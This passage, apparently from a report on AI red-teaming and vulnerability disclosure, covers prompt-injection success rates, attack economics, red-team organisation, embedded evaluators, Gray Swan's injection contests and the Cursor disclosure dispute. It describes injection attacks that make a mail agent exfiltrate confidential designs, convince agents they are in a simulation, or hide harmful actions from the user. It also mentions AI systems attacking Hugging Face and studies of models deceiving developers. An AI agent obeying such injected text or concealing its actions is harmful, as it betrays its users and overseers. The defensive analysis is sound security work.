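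Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how much this matters. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the others from Anthropic's figures in Schneier. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt success rate.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
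|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The formula is too pessimistic in all four cases, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so an average hides a few weak points. Suppose an assistant performs 100 kinds of task. An attack works 5% of the time on one of them and never on the other 99, so its average success rate is 0.05%. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen task has about a 1% chance of success, far below the 39% that the formula predicts. An attacker who makes ten attempts on each task has about a 40% chance. An attacker who knows which task is weak will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

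The setting can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. A company should therefore measure attack success separately for each tool and task rather than apply a model's average to its own product.

The formula can also underestimate the risk when attackers adapt. If an attacker learns from each failure, the 500th attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. The defender can learn too, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message. The formula is most useful as a warning that even a success rate near zero leaves some risk.

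Willison (2026), who writes about language models, discusses a case in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed. Willison thinks training has made injections much harder, but would not deploy a system in which a successful one could cause irreversible damage. As with a clean retest, 6,000 failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 0.05%, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

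### Making attacks too expensive

An attacker who pays c per attempt and succeeds with probability p spends c/p on average to succeed once. The attack is worthwhile if the expected gain is larger. Suppose that sending an email costs a tenth of a cent and a stolen design is worth $100,000. If 5% of malicious emails work, the attacker spends 2 cents on average. If better training reduces the rate to 0.05%, the cost rises a hundredfold, but only to $2. The developer would have to reduce the rate below one in 100 million to make the theft unprofitable by training alone.

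The engineering company can do more by changing the other numbers. If it blocks a sender's domain after every failed attack, and a new domain costs $10, then 2,000 attempts cost the attacker about $20,000. Most successful injections already gain the attacker nothing because of the new rule in the sending tool. Together these measures could make theft unprofitable even though the model is no harder to fool.

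Attackers also have to spend money to develop an attack. In the Gemini experiments, an effective injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to create. Defenders may spend far more. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI devoted over 700,000 GPU hours to an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many requests. The engineering company could not afford such a search, but it benefits from renting a model whose developer can afford one.

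Developers and attackers can both spread these costs. A developer's repair protects every customer, and an attack on a popular model may work against many companies. If an attack costs $50,000 to develop and works on 1,000 companies, it costs $50 per victim. NIST warns that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same weakness in another company's system soon after.

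Repeating the cycle can shorten the time in which an attack earns money, a benefit that a single before-and-after test would miss. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 and brings in $1,000 a day. The attacker needs 50 days to recover the cost, so a developer who finds and repairs the flaw within a month makes the attack a loss. A developer who tests once a year may leave the attacker ten profitable months. Even if the next flaw is just as easy to exploit, the attacker has to pay to find it.

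The argument is weaker for attackers who do not need a profit. A government that wants the engineering company's designs or a former employee with a grudge may accept a loss. Quick repairs also do not protect a design that has already been stolen.

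## Who does what inside an organisation?

Repairing a flaw within a month can make an attack unprofitable, but someone has to be responsible for the repair. Organisations divide the work in three main ways. A central red team can attack many products and report its findings to the teams that build them. Security engineers can work within each product team. In purple-teaming, attackers and defenders work through each round together. Companies adapt these arrangements, but the main jobs are usually divided as follows.

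| Job | Central red team | Security engineers in product teams | Purple-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the threat model | Product team; the red team adds its own goals | Security engineer and developers | Attackers and defenders together |
| Run the scans | Product team or a measurement team | Product team, after each change | Attackers, while defenders check their alarms |
| Repair the flaw | Product team | Product team, sometimes the engineer who found it | Defenders; attackers retest at once |
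| Stop a release | A reviewer or executive outside the product team | Often the product's own manager | Whoever the organisation appoints |

The organisation has to give a named person, such as the engineering company's head of security, the power to stop a release, because none of these arrangements determines who has it.

### How Microsoft divides the work

Microsoft combines parts of all three. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that its AI red team only identifies risks, while product teams receive the resources to develop mitigations. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, compares the team to a car's indicator light. In her comparison, the mechanics are the product developers and the platform-security staff, who build defences that many products can share. Other teams run the standard benchmarks.

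In its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme in which AI developers describe how they manage risk, Microsoft says its central red team operates independently of product teams and tests the highest-risk systems before release. Product teams also red-team their own systems, using the central team's tools and guidance.

They have to, because the central team could not test everything. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. That is roughly one operation for every 25 reviews. The comparison is inexact because the two periods only partly overlap and one operation can cover several products.

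In its February 2026 lifecycle guidance, Microsoft recommends that security staff and engineers write requirements and model threats together, an approach it calls "partnership (not policing)". It says security staff should explain how each safeguard reduces risk and supply designs that engineers can reuse. There is some evidence that Microsoft follows this advice, since more than 3,000 of its engineers attended workshops on threat modelling for agents. Its product groups also have "responsible AI champions", who help colleagues apply the company's rules day to day.

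The decision to release involves people outside the product team. A web summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process that checks whether teams have dealt with the risks before release. A council of senior executives oversees the programme every quarter. Its members come from departments including engineering and sales, so they have the authority to make teams act, but some also have an interest in releasing products.

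Microsoft describes how this worked for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars, much like the mail assistant. Staff who review sensitive uses of AI worked with the red team to identify the main risks, including jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. Cowork's developers then tested for those risks and added safeguards. Microsoft gave some customers early access in March 2026 and released Cowork generally in June.

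One safeguard makes Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original request gave permission. A similar rule might not have triggered an approval request in the false-address attack on the mail assistant, because the employee had asked it to send the drawing. A team that builds such a rule should ask its red-teamers to test what counts as permission.

### Independence against speed

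Making the red team separate helps it report results that the product's manager would rather not hear, but does not guarantee that it is free to do so. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One of them, an outsourced tester, said that leaders became furious and ordered the team to halt its attacks: "They want the blue team to win." This is one person's account, but it shows why an outside firm is not necessarily independent. The rules of engagement should limit the reasons for stopping an exercise, and the final report should include any exercise that was stopped.

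Several organisations in the study had no clear division between attackers and defenders. One safety researcher described looking up new threats, planning and running attacks, and writing a report with suggested improvements. Ren and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to limited resources and pressure to work efficiently. This arrangement differs from purple-teaming, in which people work together but somebody still has the job of defeating the defence.

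The main advantage of working together is speed. Suppose the engineering company's two outside testers find an attack on their first day but deliver their report after two weeks. The engineers take another week to repair the flaw, and the testers are next available a month later. Seven weeks pass before anyone attacks the repaired version. In purple-teaming, an engineer could change the sending tool the same afternoon the testers found the attack, and they could attack it again the next morning.

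Testers risk adopting the engineers' assumptions. The company's fix stops the model from supplying an outside address during any task in which the assistant has opened a confidential file. Testers who helped write this rule would naturally try more false addresses. Someone who had never seen it might look for any way a confidential design could leave the company, and notice that the assistant can copy the design into a message to a colleague. In a later task, the colleague's assistant can read that message without opening a confidential file, so the rule does not apply and the assistant can send the text to anyone. To prevent this, the engineers would have to make the confidential label carry over to the message.

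Automated attackers can get stuck in a similar way, as the PIPETTE experiment found when they kept rewording the same few tricks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that purple-teaming may do more than a single round of red-teaming to make attacks harder, partly because repairs can create new risks. That seems likely, but they compare it only with a single round, so it is unclear whether a joint team does better than a separate team that returns several times.

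Google's AI red team and its defenders can remain opponents during an exercise and still work together on the repairs, because the red team keeps a log. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) explains that the team records everything it does during the exercise. Defenders can use the log to tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two sides compare it with what the defenders detected and missed.

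The engineering company could use purple-teaming for its major releases and, for the annual exercise, bring in testers who did not work on the repairs. Those testers should report to the head of security. They should attack first without knowing how the repairs work, then again after learning the details, since a real attacker may eventually learn them too.

### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six early AI red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They argue that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. They warn that treating red-teaming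 as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

The absence of a blocked release is weaker evidence than it seems, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for public reports, and a company that abandons a model has little reason to publish its red team's findings. Repairing a flaw is also often better than cancelling a product. Their more serious criticism is that companies disclosed so little about their repairs that outsiders often could not tell whether the problems had been dealt with. They therefore propose questions for every exercise, including who is in charge of each mitigation, how to check that it works, and what holds those people accountable.

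In July 2025, Majumdar and colleagues criticised AI red-teaming for concentrating on finished models and objected to how organisations handle the results. They argue that the exercise is only for show unless somebody tracks the findings, ranks them and verifies the repairs. They recommend a dedicated blue team that works with the red team until the system is retired. They also want red-teaming to begin before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do.

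The engineering company could have asked at the start whether its assistant needed to send mail outside the company. If it had let the assistant write drafts for employees to address and send themselves, the false-address attack would have been much harder.

The interviews in China support the complaint about timing. Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often took place just before release, when the product was finished and testers could no longer influence its early design. They also found that scopes were narrow. At one social media company, four people each monitored part of a fixed list of keywords, and their discussions stayed within the list. The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, because the researchers recruited participants through social networks and referrals, and several participants worked at universities.

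Two examples from practice partly answer these concerns. Cowork's reviewers and red team named risks for the developers to test, so they did more than inspect the finished product. Microsoft reports that when the developers of its MAI-Image-1 image generator reviewed risks to children, they found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, whom nobody had asked for. They made the filter stricter, even though it then blocked some harmless pictures.

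Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which gives a tester another route if a manager ignores a finding. These are the company's own examples, so they show that findings can change a product but not how often managers overrule them. Microsoft says in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that many high-risk failures require expertise or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate, which is one reason to involve outside evaluators.

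### The model's supplier and the product's builder

The engineering company rents its model, so its staff cannot repair every flaw. Only the supplier can retrain the model to resist injections, and only the company can restrict the sending tool or correct its file permissions. Fabian and Rosenblatt say the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product that can act or reach sensitive information. The supplier cannot find most of these by testing the model alone. Pete Bryan, technical lead of Microsoft's AI red team, says in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that companies that deploy AI need to be able to test it themselves.

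Some flaws lie between the model and the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one that affected both GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot. An eavesdropper could accurately reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. The flaw was in how the service transmitted the replies, so retraining the model would not have helped. Whoever runs the connection has to repair a flaw like this, and a builder that reports it to the wrong company may lose weeks.

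A builder may have to wait months for a retrained model. Meanwhile, it can switch off the affected tool, require approval for risky actions, or return to an older version if the flaw is new and the supplier still offers that version. It could also try another supplier's model, but would have to repeat its tests because that model may have different weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise builders to assume that a model that reads untrusted text can produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given. A product designed on that assumption is safer during the wait. For example, the mail assistant's supplier directory stops the original false-address attack even if the model is never retrained.

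When the model's version changes, each side has information that the other needs:

- **From the supplier:** the new version's exact name, the date the old one will disappear, any changes in how the model uses tools or refuses requests, attack success rates with the number of attempts, and known flaws that remain.
- **From the builder:** any attack that works better on the new version, the settings and success counts for both versions, and whether the attack also works without the builder's own tools. The builder should replace real mail with invented examples.

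The supplier should give the builder enough notice of an update to test it. Two weeks would probably be too short for the engineering company, because shadow mode alone takes a week of its testing before a major release. The builder also has to tell its users when an update changes what the product may do, because an employee who believes the assistant only writes drafts will not check where it sends them.

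Some suppliers already publish part of this information. Since January 2026, Microsoft has issued 20 documents that describe the limits of its AI applications and platforms and what customers should do to use them safely. Its internal rules now have separate chapters for AI that it develops and for other companies' applications that it deploys. Staff who deploy an outside application must assess the risks of their particular use and record why they accept any that remain.

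Large companies can cooperate more closely with their model suppliers. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, a summary of a policy document, describes a joint board through which Microsoft and OpenAI would review the most advanced models before release. A company with 400 employees is unlikely to get a seat on such a board, so it has to rely on the supplier's notices and its own tests.

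Many other companies may rent the same model and have the same flaw. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a shared reporting system that would send each report to everyone the flaw affects. Without one, a builder that reports a flaw only to its supplier depends on the supplier to warn the others.

### Keeping what the testers learn

More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had done red-teaming for less than a year. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that reorganisations break up the relationships and shared memory that responsible AI work depends on. An organisation that relies on its testers' memories may therefore lose much of what it learned within a few years.

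Microsoft keeps a central catalogue that tracks dozens of AI risks and links them to the company's severity ratings for vulnerabilities. It is also developing internal tools that combine risk assessments, test results and incident data for product teams and executives. IT Brief UK reports that another Microsoft tool, RAMPART, turns red-team findings into repeatable tests. People may not understand an attack from the test alone, so a written account is useful too. Google's red team shares such accounts, which it calls attack narratives, with the teams concerned.

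The engineering company should give each finding a named owner and a deadline. The owner should be a person rather than a team, because each team member may assume that somebody else is doing the work. If the deadline passes, the head of security should get an automatic alert. If the owner is leaving, their manager should appoint a successor before the owner's last day.

The record should also explain why the engineers chose a repair and which alternatives failed. Three years later, a new engineer might see the supplier directory as an unnecessary delay and let the model choose addresses again. The regression test should catch that mistake, but the explanation could prevent it. When the company replaces the assistant, it should carry the forged catalogue and its history over to the new one. Majumdar and colleagues warn that people may otherwise forget how to recognise a failure once the system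 that produced it is gone.

Rotating staff spreads knowledge and brings in new ideas. A company with two outside testers could replace one each year, so that one always knows the history and the other has fewer assumptions. An engineer could also spend a month with the testers and take their methods back to the product team. Specialists are harder to rotate because few colleagues could take over their work. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, includes a psychologist, a linguist and an expert in biological weapons, according to CSO Online.

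Rotation can also limit how long anyone works with disturbing material. The mail assistant's testers will rarely see any, but people who test image generators may see it every day. Managers need to consider how colleagues share it. One of the two women Ren and colleagues interviewed felt uncomfortable when a male colleague presented sexual material to the team, and said the atmosphere was much more normal when a woman presented it. A team could describe such material in writing, blur the images by default, and let people decline to view them without giving a reason.

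## How do outside security researchers take part?

Outsiders can bring languages, professions and methods of attack that a company's own testers lack. They take part in five main ways, usually on these terms:

| Route | What they can test | Pay | Who controls publication | How results reach the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited testing before release | Unreleased versions, sometimes without safeguards | Usually offered, whatever they find | The developer, who approves each report | Written findings in an agreed format |
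| Evaluators with standing access | Internal models, records and some staff | Varies; some accept none | The evaluator, but the developer can redact | Private discussions and a full report |
| Public contest | Models or products in simulated tasks | Prizes | The organiser | The organiser passes on the attacks |
| Bug bounty | The live product, within published limits | A reward for each accepted flaw | Both sides agree on a date, normally after a repair | A security team or a bounty platform |
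| Unsolicited report | Whatever the public can use | Usually none | The researcher, who may face legal threats | An email to the developer's security address |

### Experts who test before release

OpenAI has invited outside experts to test its major models since it prepared the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain how the company chooses the experts. OpenAI's staff write a threat model first, because they have seen the early test results. They pick areas to test and ask who could harm whom in each. Then they recruit people with suitable knowledge, who can change or extend the list of areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, they included misleading pictures and bias.

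The version that testers receive affects what they can find. Testing a model without safeguards shows its underlying abilities early enough to influence training, but the findings may be out of date once engineers add protections. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the safeguards, though it may lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the live product. Only the released product has every protection, and by then the public is using it. A developer that invites testers only once must choose between early findings and realistic test conditions.

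Testers record their prompts, the model's replies, the type of harm and how serious they think it is. OpenAI's staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing rule and, if no rule covers it, whether to write one. For example, testers found that GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their recordings to develop a safeguard and a test that detects any departure from the approved voices.

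For DALL-E 3, OpenAI turned the testers' prompts into a larger automated test. GPT-4 wrote new prompts based on theirs. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it sufficiently. OpenAI can repeat such a test with little effort after every update, but the test may miss new kinds of attack because generated prompts tend to resemble the examples they came from.

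Ahmad and colleagues also point out that many testers have a conflict of interest, because they have their own research or business interests and early access gives them a head start on competitors.

The developer has more control than outside testers over what gets published. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract treats everything an unreleased model produces as confidential, so a tester who finds a serious flaw before release can't warn the public without OpenAI's permission. Several assessors have published reports under these terms, but readers can't know what OpenAI declined to approve.

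OpenAI was more open about its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. It asked outsiders to review its experiments on how dangerous the models could become after malicious retraining. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Other developers could easily do the same, which would partly address Feffer and colleagues' complaint that outsiders cannot tell what happened to a red team's findings.

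### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked the company Hugging Face, a problem that Apollo says arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this change because its business is evaluating models, but an outsider who sees only the final model can't check the company's internal monitoring.

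On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

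METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

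The table shows where readers have to trust METR, which is much better than removing text without saying so, but readers still can't check the reasoning. A report on prompt injection might need fewer cuts, because it would contain fewer secrets about how Anthropic trains its models.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from Apollo's agreement.

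| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
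| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything based on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it verified it from the system's records. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined. The rule keeps rumours out of the report but may also exclude problems that nobody wrote down.

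The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models seems more serious. Apollo argues for embedding evaluators partly because of the risks from models that a company uses long before it releases them, and Transluce cannot tell the public what it learns about those models. Its unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also disclose what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

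NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

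Payment also raises doubts about independence, because an evaluator that depends on one customer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even when the contract forbids interference. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

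Apollo and Transluce mainly study whether models deceive their developers or undermine oversight. The engineering company may be able to use their reports to judge the quality of its supplier's internal tests, but the reports will not show how often a malicious email gets past the company's mail assistant.

### Contests open to anyone

Public contests test that kind of attack, and researchers can enter without an invitation. Gray Swan, a security company, runs them on a website called Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest that OpenAI later copied to test GPT-Red, in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes.

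In each scenario, a user had given an agent an ordinary task, and the participant controlled part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. The attack usually had to cause a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one example, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model usually judged the reply. The website hid the models' names so that participants would not all pick the same target.

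After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, which a customer could not tell from the 0.5% rate alone.

Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause, so their task was easier than a real attacker's. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A real attacker who emails the mail assistant has less information but can build up an attack over several messages, which the contest did not allow.

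The prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, which is cheap for the companies that received the data. The most useful attacks came from very few people. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which were meant to convince the agent that it was inside a simulation. With small changes, they worked on nine of the 13 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A large crowd seems valuable mainly because it is more likely to include someone who can write attacks like these.

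Each AI company received the successful and failed attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK and US governments' AI security institutes received everything. The public received only 95 attacks on one open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed model. The researchers described the most general attacks without publishing them.

The contest is now repeated because old attacks become less useful as a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. On 20 October, Gray Swan relaunched Arena with its largest contest so far, called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.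 This round targeted *production agent harnesses*, the software that companies wrap around their models in deployed products.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill because the participant may have to set up a fake website or plant an image in a forum. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking.

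A falling success rate may mean that the models are harder to attack, or that the skilled attackers have stopped taking part. An organiser could distinguish between the two by including the same old model in every round. If participants also have less success against that model, the group of attackers has probably become less skilled.

### Why coordinated disclosure fits language models poorly

A researcher who finds a flaw outside a contest usually reports it to the developer, perhaps through a bug bounty. OpenAI (2025) describes a typical process in its policy on numbering vulnerabilities. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, then investigates it. Both sides keep the details private until OpenAI has a "solution or sufficient mitigation", and they agree when to publish. OpenAI credits researchers who want to be named and may pay those who reported through its bounty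 programme. Some flaws also receive a number in CVE, a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same vulnerability.

Researchers developed this process for ordinary software, where a flaw is usually in one product and a patch can remove it. The process fits language models less well in four ways.

It can be unclear which reports are in scope. OpenAI's numbering policy covers technical flaws that threaten its systems or data, but excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. Microsoft's severity ratings make a similar distinction. This division makes sense when a jailbreak only produces offensive text, but it is harder to apply when the same jailbreak can also make an agent misuse a tool. A researcher who picks the wrong channel may have a real flaw rejected.

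OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, because users don't have to install anything to fix them. As a result, public databases will miss many flaws in hosted AI products. This may be another reason prompt injection ranked so low in the incident data behind OWASP's Top 10.

When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, some failed. A reviewer may therefore fail to reproduce a real flaw, so programmes should state how often an attack has to work to qualify.

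The same attack can affect many suppliers. The researchers repeated 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks on the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. A researcher who reported one of the 44 attacks only to Anthropic would leave every other supplier exposed, but reporting it to all of them would mean negotiating with a dozen companies, any of which might leak it or publish early.

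Retraining may not fully fix a flaw. If it cuts an attack's success rate from 40% to 2%, the developer may consider the flaw sufficiently mitigated while the researcher considers it unrepaired. They could avoid some of this disagreement by agreeing at the start on a target success rate and the number of new attempts to test it with, as the engineering company does for its own tickets.

### Legal protection and shared reports

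Outside researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

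*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper, proposed remedies for most of these problems. It called for standard reports that developers can reproduce and sort, disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security flaws and protect researchers legally, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected.

Legal protection has made the clearest progress. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and promises testers legal protection. CyberScoop reports that the framework also covers research into AI safety and unintended behaviour, which earlier promises to security researchers often didn't clearly cover. The framework follows a 2022 decision by the US Department of Justice to stop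 seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research.

A safe harbour protects researchers only from the organisation that adopts it. Suppose a researcher tests the engineering company's assistant by emailing it, and the assistant replies with a supplier's confidential prices. The company can promise not to sue, but it cannot make that promise for the supplier, so it should give outside testers a copy of the assistant that contains only invented data.

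Shared reporting has advanced less evenly. Attacks from Gray Swan's contests all go to two government institutes, which could warn every affected supplier. This doesn't cover an attack that a researcher finds alone and reports to a single company.

### The Cursor dispute

Coordinated disclosure can fail even for a simple flaw in ordinary software if nobody acts on the report. *Cursor 0day*, published by the security company Mindgard on 14 July 2026, describes a flaw in the Windows version of Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. When a developer opened a project, Cursor looked for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, in several places, including the project's own folder. If an attacker had put a malicious program with the right name there, Cursor ran it without asking. The attack needed no prompt injection or jailbreak.

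By its own account, Mindgard found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and emailed Cursor's security address the same day. It received no confirmation, sent reminders and asked publicly for a contact. Cursor's chief information security officer eventually replied that an automation failure had kept the report out of the company's HackerOne process, and Mindgard submitted it again through a private bounty programme. The report was then closed as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the flaw and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard says its later requests for updates, including those to Cursor's leadership, went unanswered. It published after 211 days, when the latest version it had tested still had the flaw.

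This is Mindgard's version, and the company benefits from the publicity because it sells AI security testing. Its figures are also inconsistent, with more than 197 new versions of Cursor in one place and more than 70 in another. The developer's side appears only in the officer's explanation and the first ruling on scope, and Mindgard does not give the reasoning behind that ruling. A developer might argue that anyone who opens a stranger's project accepts some risk, because projects often contain code that can do harm when run. But programmers regularly open projects just to read them, and they would not expect this to start a hidden program.

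The usual reason to wait is that publishing a flaw before users have a patch helps attackers. That was a real danger here, because the flaw was so simple that a short description would be enough to exploit it. But users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. Mindgard advised them to open untrusted projects only in an isolated environment and told administrators how to block the malicious program, precautions that users could have taken in December.

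Waiting to publish also becomes riskier over time, because someone else may find the same flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding it each month. If the developer repairs it in one month, there is a 5% risk that an attacker finds it before users are warned. That risk rises to about 30% after seven months (1 − 0.95^7) and about 46% after a year. A delay is therefore easy to justify while the developer is working on a repair, but hard once the developer has stopped answering. Seven months seems longer than a researcher needs to wait when a flaw is this easy to find.

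A deadline in the first report would have made Mindgard's choice clearer to both sides. OpenAI, however, does not commit to strict publication dates when it reports flaws in other companies' software. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, introduced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), allows publication when, for example, the vendor gives permission or there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Flexible dates work well when a repair is difficult and the vendor cooperates, but if the vendor doesn't respond, the researcher has to decide when to publish, and users may wait for months.

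The case for publishing full details is weaker when a prompt injection works on many models. Cursor could fix its flaw completely by no longer running programs from the project folder, and users could take a simple precaution in the meantime. But publishing the exact text of a widely effective injection would help attackers target a dozen suppliers, none of which could fully fix the weakness. Waiting for a complete fix would mean never publishing. A better compromise is to describe the weakness and its success rate after a fixed period, so that companies can restrict their tools, and to give the exact wording only to people who need it for tests. Gray Swan's researchers did much the same with their most general attacks.

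### Reporting duties and the mail assistant

The law can require a company to report a flaw whether or not an outsider has set a deadline. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU must start reporting on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A researcher's private report does not trigger these duties unless someone is exploiting the flaw.

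The engineering company built its assistant for its own staff and does not sell it, so outsiders are more likely to email the company than to use a bounty platform. It should publish a security address that two people read, because Mindgard's first report disappeared when one automated process failed. It could promise a reply from a person within three working days and agree to let the researcher publish after 90 days unless both sides agree to an extension.

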